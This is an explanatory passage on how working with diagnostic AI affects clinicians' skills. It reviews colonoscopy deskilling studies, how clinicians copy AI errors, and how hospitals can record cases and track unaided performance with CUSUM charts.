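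The hospital also has to define what counts as a conflict between the clinician and the AI. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists and the AI disagreed on roughly one in ten of the 33 possible findings per X-ray, or three or four findings per image. A check for each disagreement would therefore take longer than one check per image. A rule limited to urgent findings, or to disagreements that would change the treatment, would be more practical.

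Recording a first judgement also takes time, although estimates vary. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 57 seconds longer on average when the clinician judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions. These were long written cases that took more than 10 minutes each, so the extra time was about 9% to 15%. Over an eight-hour day of 60 cases, the same percentages would add 43 to 70 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a 30-second check on every case. A short note of one diagnosis and a percentage should take much less time.

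In Aalborg, the added time would depend on how much time the labels currently save. Each patient has ten images of this kind, so doctors who spend 5 seconds instead of 15 on each save about 100 seconds per patient when all the labels are green. They would lose most of that saving if they had to read every image carefully first. But they may need some of that time to notice a tumour that the AI can't detect.

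Checking only conflicts is usually a better use of time. Suppose 12 of the doctor's 60 daily cases conflict, and she would get 4 of those and 2 of the other 48 wrong. If each check takes 30 seconds and checking corrects a quarter of the errors it covers, she would correct one error a day by spending 6 minutes on the conflicts. Checking the other cases would take 24 minutes a day and correct one error every two days, or one per 48 minutes of checking.

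Those 48 minutes could still be worthwhile if the error is a missed brain haemorrhage. The doctor and the AI agreed about the woman with the headache, so a rule that compared only their diagnoses would not have triggered a check. The rule should also cover conflicts between the AI's answer and what the doctor finds at the bedside. The doctor could also check one in eight of the remaining cases at random, which would take another 3 minutes a day and sometimes catch an error that she and the AI share.

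## What persists after months of working with AI

Checks at the moment of decision protect clinicians from errors while they are using AI. But clinicians also have to work without it, for example when the software fails or when they move to a hospital that doesn't have it. Their unaided performance may depend on how months of working with AI have affected their own judgement.

A doctor who does worse once the AI is turned off may be no worse than she was before using it. Suppose she finds a growth in 28% of colonoscopies before her hospital introduces detection software, in 34% with the software, and in 28% after the hospital removes it. Her rate has dropped by 6 points, but only to its original level. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, warn against treating such a drop as proof of harm. Even her earlier rate is an imperfect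 comparison, because practice and time would have changed her performance without AI too. It is better to compare her with similar doctors who worked without AI over the same months.

### Four lasting effects

A clinician may become deskilled, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) attributes to disuse, since every task she leaves to the AI is one less chance to practise. Or she may keep her skills but get used to waiting for the AI, and search less actively until a box appears. She may copy the AI's errors and go on making them when she works without it. She may also learn from the AI, for example if its boxes have drawn her attention to flat growths she used to overlook.

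| What persists | When the AI is off | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | She misses more than she did before AI, even when she tries hard | She recovers slowly, with practice |
| Habit of waiting | She misses more, but does better if someone reminds her to search | She recovers quickly once the AI has gone for good |
| Copied errors | She makes the AI's mistakes on the kinds of cases it got wrong | She repeats them until someone corrects her |
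| Learning | She does better than she did before AI | She keeps the gain, at least for a while |

Several of these effects can occur together. A doctor who has learned to spot flat growths but searches less carefully may find as many growths as before, so her overall rate would not reveal either change.

How fast performance drops can help distinguish a lost skill from a change in effort. In an experiment outside medicine, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with the first 12 of a series of fraction problems. After the help was removed, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than participants who had never had it. People don't forget fractions in one sitting, so reduced effort is a more likely explanation. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, and some participants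 may have passed this screening only because the AI gave them the answers. The researchers designed a second experiment to remove this problem.

### Fewer adenomas after AI arrived in Poland

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. The usual measure of a doctor's performance there is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). A higher ADR is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

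In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months or so before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

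| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

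Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, infer from the same experiment that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

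If the drop was real, lack of practice is unlikely to have caused it. In the later period, these doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than before. Reduced attention or a habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear would explain it better.

In another letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less worrying possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Their unaided ADR could then fall while other parts of their work improved. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

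In the later period, the adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still lower than before the software was introduced. If working with AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopies without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

### Other explanations for the drop

The two periods had different patients, and a change in the mix of patients (case mix) can change an ADR without any change in skill. The later group had more men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), who had adenomas more often, so this should have raised the ADR by about half a percentage point. The later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 compared with 62), which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so age could explain the whole drop only if the share of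 older patients had fallen by about 29 percentage points. The small change in median age suggests that it fell by far less.

A change that the records don't capture is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. If 795 of the later patients resembled the earlier ones and the rest were extra patients from the waiting lists, the extra patients would need an ADR of about 14%, half the earlier rate, to bring the average down to 22.4%. Such a large difference is conceivable if the least urgent patients had been waiting longest. Statistical adjustment can't settle this, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

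Even with AI on, the ADR was 25.3%, below its earlier level of 28.4%, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Patients with fewer adenomas would also explain it, as would a decline in the doctors' skill that the software only partly made up for. A habit of waiting for the software to draw a box explains it less well, since the software was drawing boxes during those procedures.

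Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest earlier ADRs, 39.7% and 29.4%, had the largest drops, of 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. Regression to the mean may explain why they fell more than the other two. It would explain the overall drop only if the whole earlier period had been unusually good, and three months of earlier records are too few to tell. Longer records could also have shown whether the ADR was already falling or usually dips in winter.

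The drop was concentrated in the five female endoscopists, whose ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The ADR of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. On average, each endoscopist did about 42 colonoscopies without AI in the earlier period and 34 in the later one, too few to tell which of them had really changed.

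*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another published objection, which is weaker than it sounds. The argument is that if doctors had lost skill, adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas should have fallen significantly, and neither did. Adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the ADR, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not fall, but doctors found only about 90 of them in both periods together, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. Many advanced adenomas are also large and easy to see, so a less attentive doctor would probably miss smaller growths first.

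Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, so they could not check whether the doctors had started to hurry. In their reply to the letters, they describe their work as "hypothesis-generating", which is fair because the ADR fell in these centres but AI is only one of several possible causes.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

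*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. The study followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had detection software, and it divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Matching patients with similar characteristics left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

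The researchers classed endoscopists as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was at least 25% before the software was introduced, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked both groups with CUSUM charts, running totals that show whether endoscopists are finding adenomas more or less often than expected. Both groups improved when they used AI, but when they worked without it, high detectors improved and low detectors showed no significant change.

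Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because it would have pulled the high detectors down and the low detectors up. But there was no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the high detectors may have improved through three more years of experience or for some other reason unrelated to AI. The lack of a significant change among low detectors also doesn't show that their performance stayed the same.

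The *Endoscopy* editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial wrongly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

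Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in Okumura's data found more large adenomas and more than twice as many cancers, as a share of patients, in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter little. If so, ADR could stay steady while detection of dangerous growths gets worse, because a trivial adenoma counts as much as a dangerous one.

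In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. He considers unmeasured differences between the patients a more likely explanation. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but it also reports 31 and 16 cancers, which would be 1.3% and 0.7% of the matched patients. Based on those counts, the difference is smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance alone. For high-grade adenomas, the reply gives rates of 4.6% and 3.0%, but its counts of 79 and 72 imply almost no difference.

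Okumura's explanation is plausible, but it also weakens his study. If the matching left sicker patients in the rooms without AI, those patients could have helped keep the unaided ADR up. The dispute is mainly about what doctors find while the AI is on, so even if Henry and East are right, it doesn't follow that doctors got worse at working without it.

### How both studies could be right

AI may cause a temporary drop that disappears as doctors get used to switching between working with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at the first few months. If the Japanese endoscopists had also lost 6 points for three months, their three-year average would have been only half a point lower. A 6-point dip would also have been hard to distinguish from chance, because they did about 200 of the matched colonoscopies without AI in a typical three-month period.

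The hospitals may also have differed in how doctors used the software. Doctors may improve if they use each box to learn what they missed, but get worse if they take it as a reason to pay less attention. Neither study measured this. Earlier detection rates don't explain why the results differ, because in Poland detection fell most at the centres that had previously had the highest rates, while in Japan the doctors with high rates improved.

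Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and also after the researchers removed it. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than at least one adenoma. This measure doesn't require a pathologist, but it depends on the doctor's own estimate of the polyp's size.

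| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, inexperienced doctors as a group kept more than half of their gain in finding polyps, probably mostly because the mix of doctors and patients had changed. The three doctors with the highest rates at the start did 41% of the group's colonoscopies before AI and 71% afterwards. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03). They conclude that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

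Pedersen and colleagues think that timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues tested them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the box could lower performance while doctors still use AI and disappear once they stop, whereas a lost skill should have lowered performance in both groups.

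The trial can't exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so their rate could have fallen by about 5 percentage points, nearly as much as the ADR fell in Poland. The software also hadn't improved their detection while they used it. Perhaps they largely ignored it and so had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

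Evidence from other specialties is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, found no direct evidence in sonography and relied on studies of other kinds of imaging.

### Errors that clinicians copy from an AI

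A clinician can also adopt an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants judged whether each patient was ill by whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. Some also saw advice from a supposed AI, which was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The correct answer was still visible on those ten, but harder to see than on the others.

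In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's advice got 2.2 of the ten images wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. A second experiment, with 199 participants, added 25 images without AI. Participants who had seen the advice kept making the AI's errors on these.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a later study, by Vicente and colleagues (2025), that used similar images and found the same effect in medical trainees. Trainees who had worked with the AI and then worked alone got 26% of the images with the 40/60 mix wrong, compared with 1% for trainees who had never seen its advice. On new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the first group chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the second group.

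On the remaining images, trainees who had used the AI made almost no errors, while the others got about 2% wrong, so the AI users had not become worse in general. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one change could produce all of these results. The AI in effect classified patients as ill once dark cells made up about 40% of the image instead of more than half, and the trainees may have adopted its threshold. This would cause errors on images close to the threshold but not on clear cases.

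A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could miss such a change. Suppose an AI regularly overlooks a certain type of flat adenoma, and an endoscopist gradually stops looking for it. If 2% of her patients have only that type of adenoma and she now misses it in half of them, her ADR falls by just one percentage point. The Polish study could also have missed part of the change, because its ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas but can also turn into cancer. In their reply to the letters, the researchers agree that the effect of AI might have been larger if these lesions had been counted.

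The experiments with cell images used simple rules that participants had only just learned. An experienced pathologist has seen thousands of slides without AI and has more reason to trust her own threshold. She may also learn from later tests that she was wrong, whereas these participants could check their judgments only against the image.

Feedback may help, but it is hard to tell real learning from a new habit. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a 2026 study by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 participants practised diagnosis with AI, some with feedback after each case, and then worked alone. On the 30 later test cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign, participants who had received feedback were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had seen only the AI's advice and 46% for those who had also seen its confidence.

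The patient had the disease in all 30 cases, so someone who had merely become more willing to diagnose it would have scored higher without learning the sign. Participants with feedback also did worse on the other 40 cases (74%, compared with 78% and 80%), and overall accuracy was similar in all three groups. The feedback group may have learned something about the sign, but we would also expect these scores if they had just started to say "ill" more often.

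### Skills that trainees never acquire

Trainees who have AI from the first day may never learn to work without it, whereas experienced doctors learned this before they began using AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that early-career physicians who rely too much on AI may not gain the experience they would normally learn from. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes the same argument about sonographers. If they learn anatomy and measurement only with AI, they may be unable to recognise when it is wrong, which they must be able to do to use it safely.

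Comparing trainees with their own past performance can't reveal this problem, because they never had the skill. Suppose a trainee who has always used AI finds adenomas in 34% of colonoscopies with it and would find them in 20% without it. Her records show no decline, and her results with AI look excellent. The hospital can detect the problem only if she does some colonoscopies without AI and it compares her results with those of trainees who learned without AI.

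*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) used records of 6,000 patients to compare the later, independent work of six endoscopists who had initially trained with or without AI. Those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). They also spent 0.8 minutes longer inspecting the bowel, which may be why they found more. Perhaps the software had taught them to look more carefully.

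However, the study included only six doctors, so it provides little evidence about training in general. The confidence interval reflects the large number of patients, but the doctors' individual abilities matter more. Among the experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial, detection rates before AI ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. If doctors differ this much, two small groups could easily be 5 points apart regardless of their training. The doctors may also have used AI when working independently, so the result doesn't show how they would do if the software failed.

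A mathematics experiment shows how much the number of groups can matter. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a GPT chatbot, a GPT tutor designed to support learning, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the chatbot scored 13.7 points out of 100 higher during practice but 5.4 points lower in an exam without AI a few minutes later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results to account for there being only 44 classrooms. The practice gain remained clear, but the exam loss could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5.

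The tutor raised practice scores by 36.1 points but left exam scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the students who used it had learned about as much as the others. For the same reason, a supervisor who watches a trainee work with AI can overestimate how much the trainee has learned.

The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring about doctors who are still learning, since the inexperienced group did not clearly get worse. But each doctor in that group had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and more without AI during its first phase. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees might never develop the visual search habits of skilled endoscopists, and these doctors had already had some chance to develop them. To test that concern, researchers would have to follow beginners who start with AI and others who start without it, and then have both groups work without AI.

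### Recovery after a long absence

If doctors do get worse, hospitals need to know how long the decline lasts. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) shows that researchers can measure this, although the cause there was absence from practice, not AI. The study uses data on US military physicians, whom the military assigns to combat deployments almost at random. The deployments interrupt their usual clinical work for varying lengths of time. Because of the near-random assignment, a change after doctors return is unlikely to reflect differences between those who deploy and those who stay.

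In the first two months after a surgeon returned to practice, patients' readmission rates were 48% higher, so a normal rate of 10%, for example, would rise to 14.8%. Surgeons regained their earlier performance within six months of returning. Obstetricians took longer, and their caesarean rates stayed higher for up to nine months.

Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret the longer effect as a deeper change in clinical judgement. After a long break, a surgeon may need to regain speed and coordination. An obstetrician also has to decide when to stop waiting for a natural birth, and may be less willing to wait after time away. Some of the additional caesareans may have been justified, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors. But a hospital that checked only readmissions after surgery might have concluded that six months was enough for every doctor.

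The study also gives a rough idea of how much practice matters. When a surgeon's recent number of operations doubled, readmissions fell by 17%, so halving the number would raise them by about 20%. The same relationship would predict about 6% more missed cases for the Polish endoscopists, who did 18% fewer colonoscopies without AI.

That is far too little to explain the fall in their ADR. If 40% of their patients had an adenoma, a fall in the ADR from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean that they missed adenomas in 17.6% of patients instead of 11.6%, an increase of about half. The comparison is crude because surgery and colonoscopy are different skills. It probably also exaggerates the loss of practice, since doctors still steer the camera and inspect the bowel when AI is on. Even so, it suggests that disuse is unlikely to be the main cause, and that changed attention and different patients are stronger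 candidates.

Fitzgerald and colleagues could detect recovery because they measured performance at several points after doctors returned. The Norwegian trial combined all colonoscopies done after AI was removed into a single figure for each group. If doctors had missed more polyps for the first few weeks and then recovered, that figure might hardly have changed.

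## Tracking a clinician's performance over time

A hospital needs to date each case and review the cases in order to notice a dip that lasts only a few weeks. The record should start before the AI is introduced, because nobody can work out afterwards how well a doctor performed before then. Natali and colleagues (2025) call for long-term studies and real-time monitoring of AI's effects on doctors' skills in *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*. Both depend on what the hospital records and how many cases each doctor handles.

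### What to record for each case

Suppose a radiologist reads a lung scan and decides there is no clot. The AI then flags one, and she changes her report. A later expert review finds there was no clot. A useful record of this case has seven items.

| Item | In this case | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | No clot | It comes before the AI can influence her |
| AI output and model version | Clot, version 4.2 | An update can change her results even if she works as before |
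| Final judgement | Clot | Compared with the first, it tells the hospital whether she moved |
| Confidence, before and after | 70%, then 90% | She may become surer without becoming more accurate |
| Time taken | 4 minutes | She may be checking less than she used to |
| Case difficulty | Blurred by breathing | Hard cases cause more errors whoever reads them |
| Verified outcome | No clot | Without it, nobody can call a judgement right or wrong |

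The hospital can learn little about her from this one harmful switch. Over several months, it can turn the same records into time series that point to different biases.

| What changes over the months | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| She gives up more correct first judgements after wrong advice | Automation bias |
| She keeps more wrong first judgements after correct advice | Algorithm aversion or overconfidence |
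| Her estimates move further towards the AI's, although the AI is no more accurate | Anchoring |
| Her confidence rises more when the AI agrees, even if both are wrong | Confirmation bias |
| She closes cases sooner once the AI has named a diagnosis, and misses more second findings | Premature closure |
| Her first judgements get worse on comparable cases | Deskilling |

Case difficulty matters because clinicians tend to use AI more on harder cases. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that heavy AI use could therefore accompany poor results even if the AI did no harm. Whoever rates the difficulty should not know how the clinician did, since a case looks harder once the rater knows that someone got it wrong.

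The verified outcome is usually the hardest item to get. Patients mostly have a biopsy or a second scan because someone suspected a disease, so if the clinician and the AI both miss one, the error may never be discovered. To find such errors, experts could review a random sample of the cases where neither found anything, without seeing either answer. Verification can also be slow. *CGR-CUSUM*, a study of hospitals that fit implants, compared monitoring methods and found that a chart based on failures within one year of surgery lagged a year behind charts that used each failure as it happened.

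The hospital also has to keep the records long enough. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested monitoring software at two NHS trusts. The software stored raw data for 30 days, and the researchers lost the records of the AI's predictions at one trust because they extracted the data too late.

### Why agreement rates are not enough

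Hospitals can easily count how often a clinician accepts or overrides the AI, because this requires no verified outcomes. But a change in the rate can be good or bad. For example, if an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 85% of cases and a radiologist agrees with it more often in December than in January, the radiologist could be accepting more of its correct answers, more of its wrong ones, or both.

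| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Agrees with the AI | Is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88% | 35% | 80% | 84.6% |
| December, if she has learned when to trust it | 95% | 35% | 86% | 90.5% |
| December, if she has stopped checking | 88% | 75% | 86% | 78.6% |

Her agreement rate rises by 6 points in both December scenarios, so the hospital can't tell them apart without knowing when the AI was wrong.

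In a study by Luis and colleagues, eight readers, four at each of two trusts, judged the AI's output on 180 old chest X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, the acceptance rate stayed at about 72%. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Luis and colleagues describe this in the abstract as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but they acknowledge in the paper that without the right answers, nobody can distinguish automation bias from justified trust. The readers at the second trust were also less experienced and did the task alongside their clinical duties, which could explain why the two trusts differed. The team included staff of Newton's Tree, the company that makes the software.

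Overriding an AI can help or harm patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bone disease. At least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. In Roser and colleagues' study of Barrett's oesophagus, the AI was right in most of its disagreements with the endoscopists. A hospital that reduced overrides would have harmed the children but helped the patients with Barrett's oesophagus.

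Two clinicians with similar agreement rates can also differ in how often they are right when they disagree with the AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants agreed with the AI in 84.1% of readings and junior residents in 81.4%. When they disagreed with it, the consultants were right 45% of the time and the junior residents 33%.

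*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that radiologists who monitor their AI commonly do so by comparing its results with the finished reports. This works if the radiologist wrote the report without AI. Otherwise, the radiologist may have copied the AI's errors into the report, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. Ten interviewees were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because they had not put it into regular use.

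### Three ways to measure unaided performance

A hospital can measure unaided performance by turning the AI off for some sessions, giving clinicians test cases, or recording their first reading of each real case.

**AI-off sessions.** The hospital should choose at random which sessions run without AI, because a doctor who could choose might turn it off only for easy patients. In the Polish centres that Budzyń and colleagues studied, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic practice with the AI off, but to preserve skills rather than measure them.

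These sessions use real patients and real working conditions, but the patients lose whatever benefit the AI offers. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 18 fewer patients over 220 AI-off colonoscopies. At the 2.9-point difference in the Polish centres, the figure would be about 6. The organisers considered AI-off days ethical because colonoscopy was routine care both with and without AI. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes standard.

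The doctor also knows that the AI is off, so she may search harder than she would if it failed unexpectedly on a busy day.

Test sets of archived cases with known answers can measure a clinician's performance without risk to patients. They can include cases of many rare diseases, which would take years to collect in routine work. They can also include cases like those the AI is known to get wrong, to check whether clinicians have started to copy its mistakes. Greengrass proposes both uses and would compare each clinician's results with her earlier ones. His proposal is part of a framework that nobody has tested yet.

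Clinicians may behave differently in a test, where they expect disease and have no patients waiting. A test on recorded video also can't measure how well an endoscopist handles the camera. Clinicians may remember reused cases, and new cases may be harder or easier. Tests also have to be long to detect small changes. If a clinician gets about 80% right on 60 new cases each time, a hospital can reliably detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more between two tests.

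If clinicians record their own reading before they see the AI's output, the hospital gets an unaided reading of every case, and each patient still benefits from the AI. This method provides far more data than the other two. It doesn't suit colonoscopy, because the AI's boxes appear on the live video and the doctor can't inspect every patient's bowel twice.

However, a clinician who knows that the AI will check her first reading may put less effort into it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. A clinician may therefore perform below her unaided ability in first readings and above her usual level in AI-off sessions and tests.

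### When measurement changes behaviour

Monitoring can itself change performance. According to *Challenges Facing the Detection of Colonic Polyps*, doctors' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) rise significantly when they know they are being monitored. *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates* found that ADR improved when doctors filled in a quality sheet for each procedure and received feedback. The doctors found more small and flat adenomas in particular, but not more high-grade ones.

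If a hospital introduces AI and detailed record-keeping in the same month, the extra attention may raise doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) while reliance on AI lowers it, which could hide a loss of skill. If the record-keeping starts a few months earlier and the doctors gradually get used to it, their ADR may fall just as the AI arrives, and the drop will be wrongly attributed to the AI. The hospital should therefore start keeping the same records early enough for the novelty to wear off before the AI arrives.

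Clinicians may also change what they write down if they expect managers to read it. Greengrass argues that a record of a clinician's doubts and provisional judgements is useful only if the clinician can be honest in it. A doctor who is 60% sure may write 90%, or wait for more information before recording anything. Greengrass would keep these records out of appraisals, employment decisions and disciplinary cases, and leave concerns about competence to the hospital's existing procedures. He also doubts whether hospitals could maintain this separation, because organisations often find new uses for data they already have.

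### How a CUSUM chart works

A hospital could calculate each doctor's unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) every three months. But it would have to wait until the end of each period for the figure, and a fall that began halfway through would look smaller than it was. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart includes each procedure's result as soon as it is known.

The Polish figures are a good example because a fall that large would matter to patients. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* describes a large study in which each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer appearing between colonoscopies. If the association is causal, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would raise that risk by about 20%.

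To build the chart, the hospital chooses the usual rate (28.4%) and the lower rate that it wants to detect (22.4%). Each procedure then gets a score based on how much more likely its result would be at the lower rate than at the usual one:

- adenoma found: ln(0.224 / 0.284) = −0.237
- no adenoma found: ln(0.776 / 0.716) = +0.080

The hospital adds up the scores, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the total reaches a limit, such as 3, the chart signals that the doctor's ADR has probably fallen.

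| Procedure | Adenoma found? | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | No | +0.080 | 0.160 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.237 | 0 (instead of −0.077) |
| 4 | No | +0.080 | 0.080 |
| 5 | No | +0.080 | 0.160 |
| 6 | No | +0.080 | 0.240 |
| 7 | No | +0.080 | 0.320 |
| 8 | Yes | −0.237 | 0.083 |
| 9 | No | +0.080 | 0.163 |
| 10 | No | +0.080 | 0.243 |

The doctor found adenomas in only two of ten patients, but the total is far below the limit of 3. If the total started at zero, she would need 38 procedures in a row without an adenoma to reach the limit. One adenoma cancels out almost three procedures without one, so the total tends to rise only if her ADR is below about 25.3%.

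The reset to zero prevents a good year from hiding a later decline. Without it, a doctor who did very well for a year could build up a total of −4, which would then have to rise by 7 points before the chart reached 3.

### How long the chart takes

At an ADR of 22.4%, the total rises by an average of 0.00929 per procedure. Dividing the limit of 3 by this gain gives 323 procedures. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that this calculation, with a small allowance for how far the total jumps past the limit, gives an upper bound on the average delay. The real delay is shorter because the reset to zero keeps cancelling the doctor's runs of good luck. A standard approximation takes this into account:

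average procedures to detect the fall = (limit + e^(−limit) − 1) / average gain = 2.05 / 0.00929 ≈ 221

If the doctor's ADR stays at 28.4%, the total has an average tendency to fall by 0.00978 per procedure, but a long run of bad luck will eventually take it over the limit anyway. The matching approximation is

average procedures between false alarms = (e^limit − limit − 1) / average loss = 16.09 / 0.00978 ≈ 1,644

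Both formulas assume the total changes smoothly, but it jumps past the limit and is cut off at zero. Correcting for this gives roughly 235 and 1,900 procedures, though the simple formulas are accurate enough for choosing a limit.

| Limit | Procedures to detect the fall | Procedures between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 | 449 |
| 3 | 221 | 1,644 |
| 4 | 325 | 5,070 |

At the Polish endoscopists' later pace of 34 unaided colonoscopies every three months, one endoscopist would take about a year and a half to perform 220. Over that time, she would find adenomas in about 13 fewer patients than at her earlier detection rate.

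One doctor would get a false alarm about once every 12 years, but with a separate chart for each of the 19 endoscopists, the group would get one every seven or eight months. Busy doctors would also get more false alarms than their colleagues because they do more procedures. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* similarly emphasises that monitoring has to allow for differences in how many patients each hospital treats.

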